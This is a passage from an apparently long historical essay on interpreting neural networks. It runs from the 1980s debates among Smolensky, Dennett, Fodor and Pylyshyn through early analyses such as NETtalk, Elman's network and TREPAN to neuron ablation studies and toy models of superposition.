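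Hillis expected that if a similar process produced an intelligence, "we would have a similar lack of understanding about how it worked". In the interview he goes further and suggests that some systems may not be understandable as stories of cause and effect at all. He gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, saying that biologists know how its few hundred neurons connect but can't explain how the whole system works. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wiring diagram doesn't give the strengths of the connections, which the builder of an artificial network can read directly. The sorting programs are a better example, since Hillis had the complete text of each. But one capable person's failure to find an explanation doesn't show that none exists.

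### Smolensky's subsymbolic hypothesis

Hillis thought that symbolic thought might well emerge from something like a network, and that people could study it without worrying about what lay underneath, much as they can study Mendel's rules of inheritance without knowing how a cell works. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky disagreed. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguishes two ways of using knowledge. A beginner in physics consciously follows rules from a textbook, while an expert often just sees the answer. Traditional AI assumed that the expert follows rules too, only unconsciously. Smolensky proposes instead that intuition works like a connectionist network, and he makes three claims about it:

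- Its state at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and its knowledge is in the weights.
- The concepts that people consciously use for a task correspond to patterns over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.
- A complete, formal and precise description is generally workable only at the level of the units, not at the level of those concepts.

The last claim rules out only a set of exact rules, written in terms of everyday concepts, that would reproduce everything the network does. It allows descriptions in those terms that are incomplete, informal or approximate, and it allows a complete account in terms of activations and weights. In the terms used earlier for Hofstadter's floating symbols, Smolensky is saying that the level of concepts doesn't quite float, because knowing which concepts are active now isn't always enough to work out which will be active next.

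Smolensky's example is the way children learn past tenses. A young child says "went", then switches to "goed" or "wented", and eventually returns to "went". If the child had stored a rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", it is unclear why the child would lose it. In David Rumelhart and James McClelland's network for past tenses, the same weights serve every verb. They can produce "went" while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular, but as regular verbs are added, training shifts those weights towards "-ed", and the network needs much more training to get "went" right again. The network never had a separate rule to forget, so "it forgot the rule and then relearned it" is a fair but rough description. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the relapse came from the training schedule, which suddenly added hundreds of mostly regular verbs to the first ten, and that children's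 vocabularies don't grow like that. If they are right, the network is a poor model of children, though it still illustrates what Smolensky means.

He compares the relation between symbols and units to that between classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is an excellent approximation in many situations, and physicists can say which ones and why. A program in a high-level language, by contrast, describes exactly what the computer will do, so a programmer can ignore the hardware.

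Smolensky also explains why the averages that work for gases may not help here. His example is a gas of 10,000 particles, all with different masses and with 500,000 different forces between them. A physicist asked for the paths of 20 particular particles would offer some averages and, if those weren't good enough, suggest using a computer. A network resembles this gas. It stores what it has learned in the differences between its weights, and averaging would discard those differences.

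Smolensky says that he is stating his hypothesis, not defending it, and that a serious test was probably at least ten years off. John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, wrote in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987) that the hypothesis was worth exploring. It is also a little ambiguous. One version says that exact descriptions at the level of concepts are not generally "tractable", which could change with better tools, but another says that the system "does not admit" them, which better tools could not change.

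Under either version, the builders of networks still have good reason to hope they can understand them. A description that is right 99% of the time doesn't meet Smolensky's standard, but it might be all an engineer needs. His claim is also about the concepts people already use for a task, so a network might have a precise description in terms of other concepts that nobody has words for yet.

### Dennett's DOG unit

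The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a different reason to expect that many parts of a network would make no sense individually. He took it from Hofstadter's attack on the Boolean dream and set it out in a 1986 paper, which he quotes at length in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (Dennett, 1989). An engineer who designs a system from the top down knows what each part is for and includes nothing superfluous. That takes foresight, which evolution and learning lack. They use whatever happens to help, and since time is scarcer in nature than material, the systems they produce should have a great many parts, only some of which have a single clear job. Evolution has also produced hearts and eyes, whose functions are fairly clear, so the argument gives a reason to expect some clutter but doesn't establish how much.

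Dennett then suggests that a statistical analysis of a trained network might find a hidden unit that is always on when the subject is dogs and never when it is cats. Other units go up and down without matching any category of interest and look like noise. If somebody disables the first unit, he writes, the network still recognizes dogs with at most a slight loss, but it stops working if somebody keeps that unit and disables the noisy ones. He presents this as a reason not to call the first unit the DOG unit and conclude that the network contains symbols after all.

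He presents this as a fact about networks but cites no experiment. It is easy to turn into one:

1. Train a network to tell dogs from other animals, and measure how often it is right on new pictures.
2. For each hidden unit, subtract its average activation for other animals from its average activation for dogs. The unit with the largest difference is the DOG unit, and those with differences close to zero are the noisy ones.
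3. Switch off the DOG unit and measure again. Dennett predicts a small fall.
4. Switch it back on, switch off the noisy units and measure once more. He predicts a large fall.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets the loss of one unit against the loss of many. Suppose the network outputs "dog" whenever the evidence adds up to more than 2. On a typical picture of a dog, the DOG unit contributes 1 and twenty noisy units contribute 0.15 each, for a total of 4. Removing the DOG unit lowers the total to 3, which still gives the right answer, but removing the twenty noisy units lowers it to 1, which gives the wrong one. Both of Dennett's predictions hold, even though the DOG unit contributes more than six times as much as any other unit.

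A better test would switch off equal numbers of clear and noisy units. Dennett's idea predicts little relation between how clearly a unit responds to dogs and how much the network depends on it. Researchers eventually ran tests of this kind on much larger networks. If the prediction holds, someone who labels only the easy-to-label units will get a misleading picture of how the network works, even if every label is correct.

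### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Defenders of symbolic AI had a reply to all of this, which was that networks might be interesting as machinery but had nothing new to offer psychology. The best-known version came in 1988 from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
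2. This is no accident, so a theory of how minds are organized has to explain it.
3. If a mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts, as a speaker builds sentences out of words, systematicity follows.
4. A network that builds thoughts this way is only a means of running a symbol system, and one that doesn't can't explain why thought is systematic.

Reusable parts are attractive because a few of them can form many thoughts. Ten names and five verbs, for example, can form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 thoughts like "John loves the girl". A symbol system that stores those 15 words and a rule for combining them has all 500 available at once. A network with a separate unit for each thought needs 500 units, and training could easily give it "John loves the girl" without "the girl loves John". A network with one unit for each word cannot distinguish those two thoughts, because both switch on the same three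 units.

Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003) explain in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation* that running a symbol system on a network would mean conceding that units below the level of symbols add nothing to an account of thinking. A psychologist could then ignore the network, as a programmer ignores transistors. Smolensky accepts that this outcome would be "a genuine defeat" for his approach.

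Smolensky denies that a network must have either exact symbols or no structure at all. Using an example from Pylyshyn, he starts with the pattern of activity for a cup with coffee and subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee. The remaining features, such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain", represent coffee as it is in a cup. The same subtraction with a can or a tree leaves something rather different, since coffee in a can is often a dry powder and coffee on a tree is a berry. These patterns still have enough in common for the network to treat them alike in many ways. So the thought has parts, but they are approximate and change with their surroundings. It is less clear whether such parts are enough, because Fodor and Pylyshyn want an explanation of why systematicity must hold, and a family resemblance between patterns makes it only likely.

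Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure can't be the main point of disagreement. Dennett doubts that thought is systematic. He says a monkey may well think that a lion wants to eat it, but there is no reason to suppose the monkey can think that it wants to eat the lion. In his view, systematicity comes mostly from language, a recent addition to much older brains. If so, connectionists would still have to explain systematicity in people, but not in monkeys.

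Language models now handle both sentences about John and the girl with ease, so networks can be systematic to a considerable degree in practice. Their success doesn't show whether they use something like symbols to do it. Smolensky would have regarded it as a defeat if networks turned out to run symbolic programs, but it would help anyone trying to understand them. The program would be an exact description of the network in familiar terms, although researchers would still have to find it.

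### Putnam and Dennett on evolution as a tinker

The 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus* that carried Hillis's essay also contained an exchange between Dennett and the Harvard philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam (1988), in *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, doubts that AI has taught anyone anything important about the mind. To explain why he is also pessimistic about its future, he borrows the biologist François Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinker who works without a blueprint, trying out whatever spare parts are lying around. If human intelligence arose this way, there may be no Master Program behind it, only "one damned thing after another". There could be astronomically many such things, in which case people may never get very far in simulating intelligence.

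Putnam thinks much of the difficulty lies in background knowledge. Even if nobody who has entered Harvard's Emerson Hall has ever been able to speak Inuit, no sensible person would conclude that an Inuit speaker who walked in would lose the language, but it is hard to say exactly what rules that conclusion out. Researchers could try to write down everything a sensible person knows, which would take generations and probably couldn't be done, or they could build a machine that learned it from people, as a child does. Putnam thinks only the learning machine would deserve to be called artificial intelligence, but says nobody had an interesting idea of how such general learning could work.

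In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, Dennett replies that Putnam has left out the most likely possibility, which lies between a mind like a crystal, with a few deep laws, and a mind that is chaos. The mind could be a gadget, a collection of elegant and improvised devices that engineers could take apart and analyse. Biology is full of such mixtures. Dennett also objects to settling the matter by argument, because philosophers have often mistaken a failure of imagination for a proof of impossibility. He prefers the attitude of AI researchers, "Build it and see". Connectionist networks were his best example, because philosophers had been guessing for years about what such systems could do and could now examine some.

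Putnam replied in his notes that he had never claimed to prove AI impossible. He said that a mind with astronomically many modifications could still have a partly hierarchical organization and many principles that explain how its components work together. If it looked like chaos when modelled as a computer, he argued, that would show only that computing is a poor language for describing brains.

Dennett's attitude has held up better on the practical question. Language models have picked up a vast amount of background knowledge from text without anyone formalizing it. Putnam's pessimistic conclusion follows only if builders must work out each of the tinker's tricks themselves, and training makes that unnecessary.

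Putnam's worry is more serious when applied to understanding. A training procedure also works by tinkering, keeping whatever reduces the error, whether or not the result is tidy. Building and testing a system shows whether it works, but if it relies on a billion unrelated tricks, explaining it could take the generations of effort that Putnam expected building it to take. Dennett's gadget is the more hopeful possibility, and only examining actual networks could show how far it applies to them.

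### McCloskey on copying and explaining

The psychologist Michael McCloskey asked what researchers would have learned even if their networks copied people perfectly. His 1991 article "Networks and Theories" discusses a network that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland had trained to pronounce 2,897 written English words of one syllable. The network got about 97% of them right and reproduced several facts about how quickly people read different kinds of words.

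McCloskey argued, roughly, that a theory of reading should specify what readers know about spelling and sound and how they use it, in enough detail for others to see why particular words are easy or hard. Seidenberg and McClelland could describe their training procedure exactly and say in general terms that the network had learned regularities in English spelling, but they couldn't say which regularities or how its weights encoded them. McCloskey concluded that the network was not a theory of reading, and that it wasn't a simulation of one either, because nobody had stated a theory for it to simulate. In terms of the four tests, its builders passed the making test, but explaining how people read requires something closer to the parts and tracing tests.

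Fodor and Pylyshyn also complain that for all the mathematics in connectionist work, "one has very little idea" what its various networks are good for in general. Seymour Papert, who had written a book with Marvin Minsky on the limits of simple networks, wanted to know which tasks are hard for a network and why. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he compares researchers who move straight from a general learning mechanism to the human mind with someone who hopes to explain a tiger's stripes by studying the origin of life. He gives the example of an exclusive-or network that settled on a solution after 558 sweeps through four cases, or 2,232 presentations, and asks for a theory of tasks that would explain that number.

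Seidenberg replied in 1993 that a network can help to explain behaviour by showing that the behaviour follows from general principles. People are slow to read rare words with irregular pronunciations, such as "pint", but read common ones, such as "have", almost as fast as regular words. A network that learns by adjusting shared weights should behave in the same way. "Mint", "hint" and "tint" all push its weights towards the wrong vowel for "pint", which appears too rarely in training to counteract them, whereas "have" appears often enough to counteract "gave" and "save". This explains the general pattern without anyone having to inspect the weights, but it doesn't explain how the network pronounces any particular word.

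The argument continued through the decade. Goldsmith (1998) responds to a critic who thought that distributed networks had no real theoretical content, and considers whether researchers should replace them with more transparent networks, in which each unit stands for one thing, or at least tie them to claims about the brain. Giving each unit one meaning would make a network easier to read, but its builders would have to choose the meanings, as Hofstadter and Mitchell did for Copycat, and could not find out what a network learns when nobody chooses them.

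McCloskey suggested that psychologists keep using networks, but in the way biologists use animal models, as simpler systems to experiment on in the hope of learning something about people. In some ways a network is a much better subject than an animal, because an experimenter can record every unit at once, switch any of them off, and then restore the network exactly as it was.

The reading network later provided some evidence for Seidenberg's side. Critics found that it was much worse than people at pronouncing made-up words such as "mave". In 1996 David Plaut, Seidenberg, McClelland and Karalyn Patterson traced the fault to the way the first network coded letters, in groups of three. The "l" in "log", "glad" and "split" appeared in different groups, so the network had to learn its sound separately in each. They gave new networks a code in which these words shared a unit for "l", and the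 networks read made-up words about as well as people do. They knew enough about how the network learned to find and correct this fault, without a full account of what its hidden units did.

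## First attempts to read trained networks, 1986–2000

Almost as soon as backpropagation let builders train networks with hidden units, some tried to find out what those units were doing. Their networks were tiny by present standards. Most did tasks whose structure the builders already knew, such as who is married to whom or which letters make which sounds, so they had a good chance of recognizing that structure if it turned up in the network.

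### Hinton's two families

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested whether a network would come up with useful concepts by itself. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. He could ask 104 questions about 12 relationships such as father, wife and niece, including who Colin's aunts are. The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relationship, so nothing in it showed that Colin was young or English.

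The input units for people connected to six hidden units, and those for relationships connected to another six. Both groups fed into a layer of 12 hidden units, followed by a layer of 6 and then 24 output units, one for each person. The network had 576 connections, not counting thresholds.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the questions, going through them 1,500 times, and then looked at the weights from the 24 people to their six hidden units. He had made the weights easier to read by using weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error shrinks toward zero, so the size of a surviving weight shows how useful it is.

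One of the six units mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Generations and branches did not appear in the training questions, but both help to answer them. For example, Christopher's wife must be a woman of his nationality, generation and branch, and only Penelope fits.

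None of the six units representing people encoded a person's sex. Every relationship on the list fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question was of no use in predicting it. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer. An observer who expected the network to sort people by sex would have looked for the distinction in the wrong set of units.

The network got all four of the remaining questions right in one training run and three of them in another. It also tended slightly to activate the matching person in the other family. The labels explain this tendency. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced very similar patterns.

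This clearly, though only partly, passes the parts test. Hinton does less on the tracing test. He explains how a later unit could combine "this person is old" with "husbands and wives are the same age" to conclude that the answer is old, but he doesn't say which of the 12 central units do anything like this.

### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987) described NETtalk, a network that read text through a seven-letter window and gave the sound of the middle letter. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units for features of speech sounds, and 18,629 weights. The version they analysed had learned the 1,000 most common English words and got 95% of the sounds right.

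NETtalk could not have just memorized English spelling. Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged its weights at random, measured how performance changed, and estimated that each weight needed only about four bits of precision, or about 80,000 bits for the whole network. Their dictionary of 20,012 words took up nearly 2,000,000 bits. A slightly larger network trained on only 1,000 common words still got 77% of the sounds in the whole dictionary right, so it must have learned regularities in pronunciation.

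Looking at single units gave only a rough idea of which ones. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. The analysis therefore moved to patterns across all 80 units:

1. List every pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the sound it has in "cat". There were 79.
2. For each pairing, average the activation of every hidden unit over all the times the pairing occurs. This gives 79 lists of 80 numbers.
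3. Join the two pairings whose lists are closest, then the next closest, and continue until everything belongs to one tree. The distance between two groups is the distance between their farthest members.

With only two hidden units, the averages might be (0.9, 0.1) for an "a", (0.8, 0.2) for an "e", (0.1, 0.7) for a "t" and (0.2, 0.9) for a "d". The "a" and "e" are 0.14 apart, so they join first. The "t" and "d" are 0.22 apart and join next. The two pairs are 1.06 apart, so the tree has one deep split, between vowels and consonants.

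NETtalk's tree had the same deep split between vowels and consonants. Below it, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and nobody could match units in one network with units in another, but the trees were nearly the same.

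That bears on Hofstadter's third question about neural complexes, whether different brains have the same ones. These three networks match at the level of patterns but not of units, since distances between patterns can stay the same even when the networks divide the work among their units quite differently.

The builders had partly built in the split between vowels and consonants, so it is a little less impressive than it looks. They described most vowels to the network by height in the mouth and most consonants by features such as "stop" or "nasal", and hidden units that produce such different outputs tend to differ too. This choice explains less of the finer groupings. NETtalk passes the parts test for patterns but not for most single units. It fails the tracing test because a tree of similarities doesn't show how seven letters produce a hidden pattern or how that pattern produces a sound.

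### Nouns and verbs from word order

Elman (1990) applied clustering to a network trained to predict the next word. The network was recurrent, meaning that it saved its 150 hidden activations after each word and fed them back in with the next one, so the hidden units responded to both the current word and the words before it.

A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman joined them into a stream of 27,354 words with no breaks between sentences and trained the network on six passes through it. Each word had its own input unit, so the encoding did not make "cat" any more similar to "dog" than to "smash".

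Nobody could predict such a stream exactly, because several words can follow "woman smash". At best, a network can give each possible word its correct probability. Elman's came close, averaging 0.916 on a scale where 1 means outputs in exactly the right proportions.

He then averaged the hidden activations for each of the 29 words and built a tree from the averages. The tree divided into nouns and verbs. The verbs split according to whether they took an object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, then into humans, animals, food and breakable things. When he replaced every "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training, "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree.

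A footnote in the paper weakens the result. Tony Plate had pointed out to Elman that the hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words. Nouns of one kind tend to follow the same words, so their averages would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman accepts this and recommends clustering individual occurrences of each word as a check. The objection is especially strong for the "zog" result, because training had never adjusted the weights from that word's input unit, and anything sensible in its position must have come from the surrounding words.

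An untrained network would have been a good control. Another safeguard is to use a language whose rules are completely known. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) did this with a small artificial grammar. The network could learn to recognize the grammar's strings perfectly, and clustering showed that its hidden activations encoded relevant facts about the whole path through the string. Someone who knows the grammar can predict what such a network will accept, so it passes the prediction test for that task. Elman's network passes the parts test only if its categories pass Plate's check.

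### The dip in the past-tense network

All of these networks developed categories that nobody had given them. The past-tense network that Smolensky used as an example seemed to show something more dramatic, the relapse and recovery that children go through when learning the past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland described it in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1985), a report that became a book chapter the next year. The network had 460 input units connected directly to 460 output units, with 211,600 weights and no hidden units. Each unit stood for a run of three phonetic features, such as a vowel between two stops.

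In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. They began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and trained the network on the set ten times. In the eleventh round they added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular. The network immediately got worse at the irregular verbs, and for up to 20 rounds it favored forms such as "gived" over the correct ones. By round 200 it made almost no errors.

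No single weight contained the rule "add -ed", so the regular endings emerged from the weights together. That does not settle whether the childlike timing was emergent too. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince supported their objection to the training schedule by noting that the dip begins exactly when the 410 verbs are added. At that point, regular verbs rise from 20% to 80% of the training list, and the opposite change could just as easily have produced the opposite curve.

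Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that their training schedule exaggerated the change, but they argued that children can learn past tenses only for verbs they already know in the present, and that a child's vocabulary grows explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of children's speech. Regular verbs made up about half of each child's verbs throughout, and a burst of new words didn't always come before the errors. Plurals are an even better counterexample. Most common English nouns are regular, so the nouns a child knows are never mostly irregular, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

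This is a convincing objection to the network as a model of children. The dip was real, but anyone who knew the training schedule could have predicted it without examining the weights. In this case, knowledge that belongs to the making test was enough to pass the prediction test.

Preschool children tend to leave verbs that end in "t" or "d" unchanged in the past tense, as adults do with "hit". In a less famous but more surprising result, the network did the same, though its builders had not designed it to. Pinker and Prince suggested several possible causes. The many regular past tenses ending in "t" or "d" might have strengthened those endings, verbs like "hit" might form an unusually consistent group, or the scoring method might favour unchanged forms. They write that "it is hard to tell", because the learning is spread over hundreds of thousands of weights. Nobody traced the behaviour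 to its cause, even though the builders had assigned a meaning to every unit.

Pinker and Prince later stressed in a letter that they had never said such networks couldn't learn the past tense, only that people don't learn it that way. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won.

### TREPAN's decision trees

Rule extraction avoids the problem of interpreting weights by describing only what the network does. The best-known method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced in 1996. It turns a network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer:

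1. Run the training examples through the network and label each with the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong.
2. Find the question that best separates the answers. It can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?"
3. Where too few examples reach a branch, invent more that fit the questions asked so far, and get the network's answers to those. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.
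4. Extend the branch with the most to gain, which is the one with the largest value of (share of cases that reach it) × (share of those on which tree and network disagree).
5. Stop a branch when nearly all its cases get one answer, and stop the whole tree at 15 questions.

If 40% of cases reach a branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 10% of them, the branch scores 0.04. A branch that only 10% of cases reach, but where the tree disagrees with the network half the time, scores 0.05 and comes first. The "m of n" questions suit networks well because a threshold unit with equal weights computes whether at least m of its n inputs are on. They are also compact, since "at least two of chest pain, high blood pressure and age over 60" replaces three separate rules.

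Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most 40 hidden units and compared its decision trees with those that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network correct | TREPAN tree correct | C4.5 tree correct | TREPAN tree agrees with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
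| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The trees were short as well. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN needed 10 questions on average and C4.5 needed 155.

The last column matters most for understanding the network. On promoters, the places where a cell starts to read a gene, the tree is right more often than it agrees with the network. The figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in nearly 6% of cases. The tree therefore predicts promoters fairly well but describes the network less faithfully, and an engineer who used it to look for the network's mistakes would miss these.

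TREPAN passes much of the prediction test, at least for cases like those in the data. It doesn't address the parts or tracing tests, because it doesn't examine the hidden units. If TREPAN were given only 0s and 1s, it would produce the same tree for the two exclusive-or networks that reach the same answers by different procedures, and the tree would not show that they differ on sensor readings.

### Dawson's chord network

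The psychologist Michael Dawson and his colleagues at the University of Alberta wanted to explain the hidden units themselves. In the 1990s they began to use "value units", which are most active when their total input is close to a particular value, usually zero. They plotted a hidden unit's activation for each training example as a dot on a line. The dots often fell into a few narrow bands, and the researchers looked for what the examples in each band had in common.

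A chord-classifying network from the following decade is a good example. Dawson (2013), in *Mind, Body, World*, describes it as having three hidden units and 12 input units, one for each note of the piano's octave. According to Yaremchuk and Dawson (2008), it sorted chords into major, minor, dominant seventh and diminished seventh, whatever their key. Chords of the same type can have no notes in common, as with C major and F sharp major, which makes the task harder.

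The weights followed a simple pattern. Two of the hidden units treated notes four semitones apart as equivalent, which divides the 12 notes into four "circles of major thirds", such as C, E and G sharp. The third treated notes two semitones apart as equivalent, which gives two "circles of major seconds". One contains C, D, E, F sharp, G sharp and B flat, and the other contains the remaining six notes.

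A simplified version shows why this helps. Its third unit has a weight of 0.5 from each note in C's circle of seconds and −0.5 from each of the others, and its activation is e^(−π × total²).

| Chord | Notes in C's circle | Other notes | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C diminished seventh (C, E flat, G flat, A) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C major (C, E, G) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| C minor (C, E flat, G) | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.46 |
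| C dominant seventh (C, E, G, B flat) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

Moving a chord up by one semitone moves every note into the other circle. The total changes sign, but the activation stays the same, so the unit gives the same result in all 12 keys. A plot of its activations would have three bands, one for diminished sevenths, one for dominant sevenths, and one for major and minor chords together. The circles of thirds can separate major chords from minor ones. C major has two notes from C's circle and one from G's, while C minor has one from C's and two from G's. Yaremchuk and Dawson found that the three hidden activations in the real network place the chords in a simple space that the output units can easily divide by type.

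The analysis also predicts that the network will classify the cluster C, C sharp, D, E flat, which nobody would train it on, as a diminished seventh. Both chords have one note from each circle of thirds and two from each circle of seconds. If the weights within each circle are equal, every hidden unit receives the same total from both, so the network must classify them the same way. Dawson's method therefore passes the parts and tracing tests on this network, and for the prediction test it gives a definite answer that anyone with the network could check.

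Musicians know these intervals but don't usually sort chords this way. The book *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* describes networks that treat the 12 notes as three or four, and calls this a "wildly different" view of music. Smolensky's hypothesis allowed for a network that could be described precisely in unfamiliar concepts, and the chord network comes close. Yaremchuk and Dawson (2005), in *Chord Classifications by Artificial Neural Networks Revisited*, had reported another solution, which used circles of major and minor thirds.

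### Why larger networks defeated these methods

Few people followed Dawson's example. As late as 2023, Perez, Ma and colleagues remarked in *How Do Artificial Neural Networks Classify Musical Triads?* that cognitive scientists often use networks without looking inside them. Lack of interest was part of the reason, but the methods also relied on conditions that larger networks seldom meet.

Hinton and Dawson could interpret the weights into a hidden unit because each weight came from a labelled input, such as a person or a musical note. In a network with dozens of layers, most units receive their inputs from other units that nobody has labelled. There are also far too many units to examine one by one. At one minute each, a million units would take almost two years of nonstop work. NETtalk had already shown that many units would have no single label.

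Clustering is better suited to networks whose units each respond to several things, but the researcher has to supply the categories. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used 79 letter-sound pairings, and Elman used 29 words. Nobody has a list of everything a language model might represent, and researchers trained sparse autoencoders much later, partly to produce one.

Craven and Shavlik thought that TREPAN would scale well, and by the standards of 1996 it did, since their largest task had 64 inputs. But its trees are readable only if each input means something on its own, such as whether a patient has chest pain. Knowing whether pixel 300 is dark explains very little about a handwritten 7, because the next 7 might be slightly further to the left. A language model is even harder to describe with a tree, because its input can be thousands of words long and its output is a probability for every possible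 next token. A tree with 15 questions could describe only a tiny part of what the model does, and a tree that described most of it would be about as hard to read as the network.

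## What neurons and features represent, 2012–2026

To work out what a unit deep inside a large network represents, an experimenter can show the network thousands of pictures, record how strongly the unit responds to each, and look for what the pictures it responds to most strongly have in common. Nobody can label the unit's inputs, as Hinton could in his family-tree network. From about 2012, researchers using this method found some units that seemed to stand for faces or dogs, and others that didn't seem to stand for anything in particular. They still disagree about whether to describe a network one neuron at a time or in terms of patterns across many neurons.

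### Face neurons, and a neuron for cats and cars

In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a network with about a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. They then tested its neurons as face detectors on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, even though the network had not been trained to detect faces. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%.

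In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found an even clearer case in a network they had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. That unit alone could sort film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. Holding the unit at a high value while the network wrote made the text enthusiastic, and a low value made it scathing.

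Other neurons were hard to label. One in InceptionV1, an image network, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In October 2023, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, described a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. The definition depends on what counts as unrelated, a question that later became a large part of the dispute.

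### Testing the DOG unit

Dennett had guessed that a network might hardly miss its DOG unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested guesses of this kind by switching off clear and unclear units one at a time. They used three image networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for ten kinds of object, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each unit they computed

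selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, and one that averages 0.5 and 0.4 scores only 0.11.

A unit's selectivity was a very weak predictor of how much damage ablating it would do, which seems to support Dennett's guess. In the digit network, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In the 11-layer network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective units did no more harm than ablating the others.

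A unit that matters only for dogs has little effect on overall accuracy when dogs are one of ten equally common classes. If removing it cuts accuracy on dogs from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by 3 points, less than if removing an edge detector lowered accuracy on every class by 4 points. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found roughly this pattern. Some neurons encode general features and strongly affect overall accuracy, while class-specific neurons have a smaller but still noticeable effect. Switching off two neurons together also often reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, a sign that each could partly make up for the loss of the other.

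*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains that switching off a unit in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit in the first place. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos therefore added a penalty for selectivity to the training error. They found that a network for the ten kinds of object could do equally well with 2.5 times less selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests on these grounds that class selectivity may be a red herring.

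That goes a little too far, because ordinary training still produces selective units even though networks can manage without them. Anyone studying an ordinary network has to account for those units. Morcos and his co-authors also concede that they measured selectivity for classes, not for simpler features. A neuron that responds to any floppy ear would be easy to label, but it would score only moderately as a dog detector if many of the other animals also had floppy ears.

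### Storing three features in two dimensions

Polysemantic neurons might be a sign that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons. It could then store them as overlapping patterns, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show when this happens. Its input x is a list of features, such as "there is a floppy ear here", most of which are 0 in any one example. The network squeezes the list into a shorter list of numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original:

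- h = Wx
- output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0.

Suppose there are three features and h has only two numbers. Three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane, but they can be 120° apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of them overlap by the cosine of 120°, which is −0.5. With b = 0 the network gives these results:

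| Features present | x | WᵀWx | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Two | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

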